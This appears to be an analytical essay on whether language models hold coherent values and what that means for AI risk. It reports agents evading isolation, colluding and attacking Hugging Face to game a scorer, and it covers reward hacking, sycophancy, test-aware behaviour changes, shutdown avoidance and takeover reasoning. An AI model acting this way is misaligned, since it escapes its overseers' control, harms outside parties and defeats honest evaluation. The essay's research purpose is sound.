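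These figures are a good reason to distrust any ranking of such outcomes that comes from a single method. They are weaker evidence that the models have no stable values, because the calculation covers only differences between models. If all five models ranked weight deletion last in every test, as would be expected from a stable shared value, that agreement would add nothing to the 12.4 per cent. The tests may also measure different things. A model could avoid shutdown in a forced choice and still accept it in the game, where the instructions tell it to collect as many points as possible. Hung used only one deployment context, so his results can't separate the effect of the test from the effect of the setting.

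### Why the capability trends can all be true

The studies of how coherence changes with capability seem to contradict one another.

| Measure | Trend as models become more capable |
|---|---|
| Preference cycles in stated choices | fewer, in Mazeika and colleagues' forced choices |
| Preference cycles in choices the model carries out | fewer when Wang and colleagues offered questions to answer, unclear for professional tasks |
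| Choices that respect every step of a ladder | no clear rise, according to Ajayi and colleagues |
| Error-incoherence | Hägele and colleagues found a fall on easy questions and a noisy rise on the hardest |
| Match between stated values and choices in dilemmas | a rise under only one of the three sets of answer options that Mahajan and colleagues tried |
| Sensitivity to deployment context | highest in the most capable of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested |

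A single change in a model can move the quantities these measurements track in different directions. Suppose a model becomes more decisive, so that the log-odds of every choice triple, but its preferences otherwise stay the same. Before the change, it prefers A to B and B to C with log-odds of 1, and A to C with log-odds of 2. On one ladder, its log-odds fall from 1 at step 4 to 0.8 at step 5.

| | Before | After |
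|---|---|---|
| Cycles among A, B and C | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| Win rates at steps 4 and 5 of the ladder | 73%, 69% | 95%, 92% |
| Error-incoherence if the preferred answer (log-odds 1) is right | 73% | 95% |
| Error-incoherence if the preferred answer (log-odds 1) is wrong | 27% | 5% |

The model's ranking and the relative strength of its preferences haven't changed, but the cycles nearly disappear, so a reader who saw only the cycles would conclude that the model had become far more coherent. The ladder fails both times, and error-incoherence rises or falls depending on which answer the researchers count as right.

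More decisive choices produce fewer cycles even if the values behind them are no better ordered, and this may be happening in real models. Wang and colleagues also measured how far each model's choices were from an even split, after removing the effect of position. Preferences grew stronger with capability, with correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for professional tasks. It would therefore be more informative to compare each model's cycle count with that of an equally decisive chooser with a single ranking.

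The ladder test has the opposite problem, because it counts a tiny dip the same as a reversal. Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely the best curve without dips fits each model's win rates. The fit averaged 0.93 out of 1, so the typical failure is small. A rough ranking that gets the close comparisons wrong is compatible with both their finding that 40 per cent of curves break the order and Mazeika and colleagues' finding that cycles are rare.

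### Decisiveness, reasoning and distillation

Greater capability usually comes with other changes, and several of these could affect coherence scores without any change in values.

Training as an assistant tends to make a model's answers more deterministic. Ajayi and colleagues' base model had by far the lowest ladder score, yet the step helped to predict its choices on 99 per cent of the ladders. The base model therefore already responded to the valued features, and later training may partly make those responses firmer. Determinism also affects how large a shift appears. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared differences between languages with the variation between repeated runs at a temperature of 0.5. At a lower temperature the runs would vary less, so the same difference between languages would look larger.

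Models' answers can become more consistent as capability grows even if the models have no values. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reworded maths problems and found that answers failed to match 17.7 per cent of the time for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, but only about 3 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Better models misread fewer sentences, which should make their answers to value questions more consistent too. A study of values can correct for this by including factual questions of similar length and difficulty and checking whether consistency rises more on the value questions.

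The effect of reasoning is harder to separate from that of capability. Of Wang and colleagues' 20 models, the six with the lowest capability scores all ran without reasoning, while the six with the highest reasoned either always or adaptively. The fall in cycles across these models could therefore come from general capability or from reasoning before choosing. Running the same weights with reasoning on and off is a better comparison. On the ladders, reasoning usually raised the scores, and Ajayi and colleagues report that the gains tended to be largest on topics where the models were already fairly coherent. They take this to mean that reasoning helps a model use an existing order and doesn't create one. That is plausible, but it may also be easier to reason well about whether a species should survive than about religion, whatever the model's values are.

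Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs. Ajayi and colleagues suggest distillation as a reason why GPT-5.4-Mini did better on the ladders than GPT-5.4. The small model might learn the larger model's usual answers but miss some of its rarer lapses, and so end up more consistent. This is a conjecture, since they didn't compare distilled models with similar models trained in another way. But if it is right, small models are a poor stand-in for less capable ones. Their values may be those of a much larger model, in which case a plot of coherence against size would look flat even if coherence grew with the scale of the original training.

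### Training for consistent answers

Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Position* (2026) argues for doing this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between answers to related prompts, such as paraphrases or different users' framings of the same request. A model trained this way would do well on paraphrase tests because it was trained on the same task.

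Such training could create a firm preference quickly. Suppose a model picks A 60 per cent of the time, and its developers repeatedly sample three answers, take the majority and train the model to match it. When the model picks A with probability p, the majority is A with probability 3p² − 2p³. If the model learns to match the majority exactly, its rate of picking A rises to 65 per cent after one round, then to 72, 80, 90 and 97, even though nobody has told it which answer is better.

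Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods of this general kind. They first trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, which produced 108 faulty models. Most of the methods had a model generate answers, selected or revised some of them, and trained the model on the result. For example, one method had the model generate three answers and trained it on the one to which it had assigned the highest probability.

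Consistency training generally reduced reward hacking, and two of the methods did so in 80 per cent of runs, but it usually made sycophancy worse. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method, reduced this behaviour. Africa and Mani hypothesise that pressure for agreement removes bad behaviour that comes and goes but strengthens bad behaviour that is already stable. In their own experiments, however, training a model on its own answers without selecting among them explained much of the improvement, so agreement can't be the whole cause.

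Their paper is relevant partly because related methods are already common. It lists Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 among the models whose developers sampled several answers during training and kept the best. A newer model may therefore be more consistent because it had more of this training, which would undermine the claim that coherence emerges by itself as capability grows. The newer model could still have stable dispositions, because a disposition produced by training, such as reliably flattering users, is still real.

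The match between what a model says and what it does can also come from training. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its stated rule correctly predicts its behaviour. If the model says it refuses a certain kind of request but complies, training can improve the match by making it start refusing, which makes it safer, or by making it state a laxer rule, which does not.

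Consistency training can also succeed trivially. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers first trained a medical model only to agree with itself across paraphrases, and it learned to give the same answer to every question. Adding a reward for correct answers prevented this. Value questions often have no correct answer to reward, which is one more reason to include cases where the choice should change.

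### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may notice that it is being tested and change its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training probes on the activations of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. For every model, the best probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contain information that helps separate the two kinds of prompt, though the probes might detect only that test questions tend to be tidier. The paper also cites earlier evidence that awareness of tests grows with model size.

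Betley and colleagues examined whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. They repeated their experiment on bets and donations, but added a sentence telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation of its behaviour. This greatly reduced the models' tendency to shift their estimates towards the good cause. Without the added sentence, most models showed little or no sign of suspecting a test, though the summaries of their reasoning may have omitted such suspicions.

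The sentence may have worked as a hint to behave well, apart from making the model believe it was in a test. Either way, if newer models recognise the experiment more often, this bias will shrink, and researchers tracking it over several generations of models may wrongly conclude that the models' preferences influence their work less.

Wang and colleagues think this is less of a problem for their results, because their models had to do the tasks they chose and most of the choices had no obviously right answer. This argument is fairly strong for a choice between sorting 20 words and sorting 40. Their models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, which a model trying to impress an examiner would be unlikely to do.

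### A study that could count against each reading

A study could separate the explanations by giving several generations of models the same questions, in the same contexts and with the same sampling. A workable design could use 200 choices, half of them close, in five contexts with six descriptions each. Each question would appear in both orders, with 20 samples at a temperature of 1. That comes to 240,000 answers per model, about as many as Trhlik and colleagues collected.

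The bare question should be one of the five contexts rather than the baseline for the others, because Trhlik and colleagues found that it produced the second most unusual rankings of their five settings. None of the contexts should give the model a good reason to choose differently.

The researchers would fit the models' choices under four descriptions of each context, then predict their choices under the other two and their choices between new outcomes. They would compare predictions based on a single ranking for all contexts, a separate ranking for each context, and only superficial features such as length, position and word frequency. For a smaller set of choices, the model would have to carry out the consequences. With open models, the researchers could also steer the activations and test whether the same intervention has the same effect in every context.

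| Reading | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Noisy-expression | separate rankings for each context predict choices under new descriptions clearly better than a single ranking does |
| Context-dependent | a single ranking does just as well, or the advantage of separate rankings disappears under new descriptions |
| No-stable-values | either kind of ranking predicts new cases and choices with consequences clearly better than superficial features do |

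The researchers have to decide what "clearly better" means before they collect any answers. Hung did something similar on a smaller scale. Before his main run on 12 August 2026, he recorded four predictions and what would count against each, and he committed to reporting a null result if his main figure fell within the range that simulated data without the effect would produce. He kept these records in his own repository, so registering them with an independent body would be better.

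The researchers could test the analysis on small models trained to have a known structure. Some would follow one ranking, others would follow a different ranking in each context, and others would give arbitrary answers that depend on the wording. If the analysis can't distinguish these models, its results on a commercial model are weak evidence of that model's structure.

The measurements would also need a rule for missing answers. In Hung's study, the question about trading one outcome for another got usable answers 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.3 per cent for the game with costs in words. Hung had to leave out three models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Excluding models that decline to choose could remove exactly those with no settled view. A future study should therefore record refusals as a type of answer, and part of it should let models say that the options are equal or that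 it depends.

To see how the results change with capability, the researchers would repeat the whole comparison for each generation of models, with reasoning on and off where possible. For models that answer without reasoning, they could adjust the temperature until all the models are equally decisive on average, so that a change in average decisiveness alone can't produce a trend. If the hot mess hypothesis extends to values, the share of variation that no ranking explains should grow with capability. A steady decline in that share would count against extending the hypothesis to values, provided that the share doesn't fall just as fast for factual questions and that telling the models about the test doesn't change the result.

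Outside researchers can do all of this only with open models, where they can inspect the activations and sometimes compare versions from before and after assistant training. With closed models, they usually can't tell how much consistency training a new version received, and older versions may no longer be available. Hung notes that Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of the models it retires, so the company could run the comparison on its own past models.

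## What inconsistency changes in the case for AI risk

The older argument about AI risk requires a system that has a wrong goal and pursues it consistently. To take control of something important, the system would have to keep the same goal for as long as the plan took and behave well in front of its overseers until it was ready to act. If it ran as thousands of copies, they would all have to share that goal.

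Inconsistent values make it harder for a model to carry out a plan across many conversations. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, a separate conversation handles each one, and the model favours the plan's goal in 90 per cent of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that it favours the goal in all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the model favours the goal only half the time, the chance is about one in a million.

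The failures that remain would be more like industrial accidents. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes an example from Hägele and colleagues' blog post, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an accident could kill people, but the AI wouldn't be trying to stop anyone from preventing the next one. Sohl-Dickstein adds that erratic failures show up early, because an incoherent system would misbehave at every stage of its development, giving engineers time to notice. A coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until the difference mattered.

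This argument is reasonable. Its supporters claim that inconsistency makes the more frightening of the two kinds of serious AI failure less likely, without claiming that erratic AI is safe. Whether they are right depends on how coherent an AI system would have to be to fail in that way, and for how long.

### A goal that lasts for one task

The 12 per cent figure depends on each step being an independent draw. The steps of one long task aren't independent, because everything the agent does follows from a record that already contains its aim and its work so far. Suppose an agent adopts a harmful aim at the start of one run in ten and then sticks to it. A tenth of its runs will pursue that aim through all 20 steps. For an agent that drew its aim anew at every step, with the same one-in-ten chance of a harmful one, the proportion would be 0.1²⁰, effectively zero. A researcher who asked one question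 per conversation would find the two agents equally inconsistent.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

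Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. They shared the aim of getting the test's automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They kept up the wider effort for days and divided the work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

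The agents also planned and coordinated poorly. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They could have passed by submitting answers they had learned to produce within hours of making contact. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another proposed an experiment that would help the group, then cancelled its own version minutes before it finished because the risk to its own score was too high. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents achieved their overall aim during the period they studied, but the agents got deep into another company's systems while trying.

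The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can pursue a goal together, persistently and against their developer's wishes, within one episode, but much weaker evidence about lasting values. The agents' aim came from the test, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

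About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single research model, so the 700 participants are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about AI systems. The 90 per cent figure also covers only agents that were already on the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Not all the agents on the board took part, and Wijk and colleagues quote one that judged the activity malicious and decided not to join.

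A defender of the reassuring argument can reply that a goal tied to a task should end with the task. Such a goal gives an agent no reason to wait through a year of good behaviour, and people can stop the agent by ending the run. The July records partly support this, since activity fell sharply after a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the message board had shut them down.

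But written records can preserve an aim after the run in which it began. One agent passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent went on to coordinate much of the group's work. This can happen without any lasting value in the model's weights, as long as the successor finds the notes and has its own reason to use them.

The incident is also a reason not to rely on early warnings. Failures did appear early, as Sohl-Dickstein predicted, but noticing them wasn't enough to prevent a larger one. According to OpenAI, agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July, the agents used an internal system so heavily that they caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the affected system, and approved a restart on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

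### More capability, less of it coherent

Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula for how effectively a system reaches its goals multiplies its total capability by the share it applies coherently. A system may therefore become more effective even as it becomes less coherent, if its total capability grows enough to offset the smaller share.

In the table, the coherent share falls to three eighths of its previous value each time capability grows tenfold.

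| Capability | Share applied coherently | Applied to the goal | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 11.25% | 112.5 | 887.5 |

The power behind the system's goal rises from 8 to 112.5, even though its falling coherent share, viewed alone, would suggest that it is turning into a hot mess. The capability it uses for everything else rises even faster. On these figures, determined pursuit and erratic behaviour both become more dangerous. The second system's coherent share would have to fall to 8 per cent for it to be no more effective than the first.

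A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* distinguishes two kinds of coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. Google is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can organise far larger projects. The commenter grants that the first AI systems more capable than people may have low relative coherence, but thinks they would be dangerous anyway, just as people with no single overriding purpose can destroy an anthill because they want a patio there and are far more powerful than the ants.

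The best reply is that Sohl-Dickstein's formula may overestimate what incoherent systems achieve, because it treats their leftover capability as idle when some of it could undo their own work. If 25 of the second system's 70 leftover units undo what its other 30 units have achieved, the net result is 5, less than the weaker system managed. Long plans could be even more fragile, because one careless step can ruin all the earlier ones.

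Experiments are needed to tell which of these is closer to the truth, as Sohl-Dickstein himself says. The July agents are one informal case. They sometimes overwrote each other's work and set off false alarms, and Wijk and colleagues warn that some of the coordination may have distracted from the goal. The investigators still think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In that case, at least, these problems didn't cancel the gain from having so many agents.

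Groups can also correct some of their members' inconsistency. If three independent copies vote on every step of the 20-step plan, and each favours the goal 90 per cent of the time, the majority favours it with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. This raises the chance of getting through all 20 steps from 12 to about 57 per cent. Voting strengthens whatever lean the copies share, so it doesn't help if each copy favours the goal only half the time.

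### Whether the inconsistency will last

The hot mess hypothesis is a claim about a trend, which some people expect to reverse. The traditional argument for a reversal is that incoherent agents incur losses, for example to a money pump, and that a sufficiently capable agent should notice these losses and stop incurring them.

Writers on AI safety have often used a supposed theorem to argue that advanced agents will maximise expected utility. According to this theorem, any agent whose behaviour doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would be better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument assumes that advanced agents will avoid such strategies. Its proponents usually add that expected utility maximisers will tend to seek power and resist being shut down.

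In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replied that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. Other theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

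The weak point is completeness, the requirement that an agent have a view on every pair of options. Thornley gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the matter. It doesn't, so the person has a gap in their preferences. A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg and the dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. Someone who accepts both trades has lost a dollar for nothing.

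An agent can prevent this with a simple policy of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The owner who gave up the egg and the dollar would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. She never preferred the egg to the album, so refusing does not go against her preferences. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences, without making it act against those preferences. If so, an agent can avoid exploitation without becoming an expected utility maximiser.

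One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* complained that the post defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of coherence arguments, uses the term for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour is coherent in some corresponding way. Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, objected that the theorems are real and that a critic needs a stronger case against completeness.

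Thornley seems right that nobody has proved the strong claim, but his defence covers only some kinds of inconsistency. He assumes an already quite orderly agent, whose strict preferences are transitive and which knows what trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. His defence doesn't cover a model whose choices form a real cycle, or whose answer depends on which option comes first. Pressure to avoid losses could remove those faults but leave gaps in the model's preferences, producing an agent that is reliable in practice but has no view on some questions.

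Any such pressure depends on the losses having consequences for the system. A chatbot that contradicts itself about kayaks and horses loses nothing, because no trader follows it from one conversation to the next to exploit the contradiction. Grace's argument for a force towards goals therefore needs a mechanism that penalizes inconsistency, and training is the obvious one.

Companies reward agents for finishing long tasks, and an agent that loses track of what it is doing doesn't finish. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* accepts that a system could become more capable at familiar problems without becoming more coherent over time. But solving a new problem requires carrying out a long series of steps coherently, and the industry is trying to build that ability. A less coherent product would also struggle to compete with one that had it.

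This pressure is strong, but it acts mainly within a task. An agent can learn to keep its aim through a week of programming without having the same values when it acts as a tutor, a companion and a programmer. Developers could also push for consistency between settings. Ajayi and colleagues propose using their coherence test as a reward signal in future training. This could change a model's inconsistent values even if nothing ever exploited them.

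Reflection could also make AI systems more consistent, even if no developer aims for consistency. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people may do when they form an organisation around a mission. The evidence from current models is mixed. Reasoning before answering usually improved the ladder scores in Ajayi and colleagues' study, but Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less consistent when models happened to reason for longer.

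For reflection to have a lasting effect, its conclusions also have to be saved. A model that resolves a conflict between honesty and kindness in one conversation will face it again in the next unless its conclusion goes into a memory, a shared record or new training data. An agent that reflects on a gap in its preferences may also sensibly decide to leave it open. Reflection therefore gives us some reason to expect fewer contradictions in systems with lasting memory, but not a complete ranking of their preferences.

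Sohl-Dickstein says that if intelligence and coherence start to rise together, we should take that as a warning sign of the more frightening kind of misalignment. The sign would be easy to misread, because a model can also become more consistent just by becoming more decisive.

### Trusting a model that changes between settings

Inconsistency limits what people can learn from a system's good behaviour, even if it also limits the harm the system can do, as the reassuring argument holds. This is why Ajayi and colleagues think coherence is probably necessary if people are to rely on an AI agent to act safely in situations unlike those in its training.

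Inconsistent values make a model's safety harder to test. Suppose a company draws 30 settings at random from those in which customers will use its model, and the model behaves well in all of them. If its behaviour in one setting doesn't help predict its behaviour in another, the result is still compatible with bad behaviour in almost 10 per cent of settings, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Running each test a thousand times wouldn't help, because it would only provide more information about the same 30 settings. If the model had one stable set of values, far fewer settings might be enough.

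The July investigation ran into this difficulty too. There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had. They also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. They had to judge its conduct as a research assistant almost from scratch, even though they were also investigating its conduct in the attack.

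However, making a model more coherent could also spread bad values. Imagine a model that behaves well in 90 per cent of settings and badly in the other 10 per cent. Its developers train it to behave the same way everywhere, and the chance of each outcome matches its current share of settings. The training replaces certain bad behaviour in a tenth of settings with a 10 per cent chance of bad behaviour in all of them and a 90 per cent chance of bad behaviour in none.

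The expected share of bad settings is 10 per cent in both cases, but the expected harm is the same only if harm grows in proportion to that share. If copies in different settings can help one another, harm will grow faster than that. Suppose it is proportional to the square of the share. The inconsistent model, which behaves badly in 10 per cent of settings, then scores 0.1² = 0.01. The consistent model, which has a 10 per cent chance of behaving badly in all of them, scores 0.1 × 1² = 0.1, ten times as much. A developer who could steer the training towards good behaviour would do much better than chance, but such steering is difficult. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training usually made sycophantic models more sycophantic.

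Coherence also has both benefits and risks when agents work together. Ajayi and colleagues cite work suggesting that stable commitments help AI agents cooperate, which is good if the task is harmless, such as negotiating a timetable. But the July agents developed holds, vetoes and signed messages to make their cooperation more dependable, and used them to try to cheat.

These two worries conflict less than they seem to. Ajayi and colleagues require reasonable values as well as coherence, and nobody on the other side thinks unpredictable conduct is desirable in itself. The practical disagreement is about whether to make a model consistent first or find a way to check its values first. Making a model more consistent before anyone can check its values removes one of the few limits on the damage from bad values. But a model that stays inconsistent is hard to check, because results from one setting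 don't carry over to others. A sensible compromise is to train for consistency on narrow matters first, such as giving the same answer when the options are reordered, where consistency can't spread a bad value very far.

### Erratic failure or determined pursuit

If the noisy-expression reading is right, inconsistency is only temporarily reassuring. Developers have good commercial reasons to remove the noise, and as they do, the model's underlying disposition will guide more of its behavior. A model with a good disposition would become safer, because it would fail erratically less often and act on that disposition more reliably. But a model with a bad one would steadily pursue a wrong goal instead of lapsing occasionally, as it does today. Testers should therefore care more about what a model tends to favor than about how much its answers vary.

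On the context-dependent reading, a plan that needed a model's help as a tutor, a programmer and a companion would probably fail, because the copies in those roles wouldn't share an aim. But copies in the same setting would tend to go wrong in the same direction, and a company may run thousands of them at once. The behaviour of the July agents fits this reading, although it would also fit a stable disposition or an aim that came entirely from the test. Sohl-Dickstein himself has called losing control of a collection of hot messes a worryingly plausible risk.

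The no-stable-values reading shifts the balance furthest towards accidents. A system with no lasting values has no wrong goal of its own to hide or protect between tasks. It could still pick up a goal from an instruction, a scoring rule or another agent's message, and pursue it hard until the run ended. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly, but a plea for maximum effort changed their work a good deal. The danger of such a system pursuing a goal with determination would depend mostly on what people asked it to do, how long they let it run, and what it could access.
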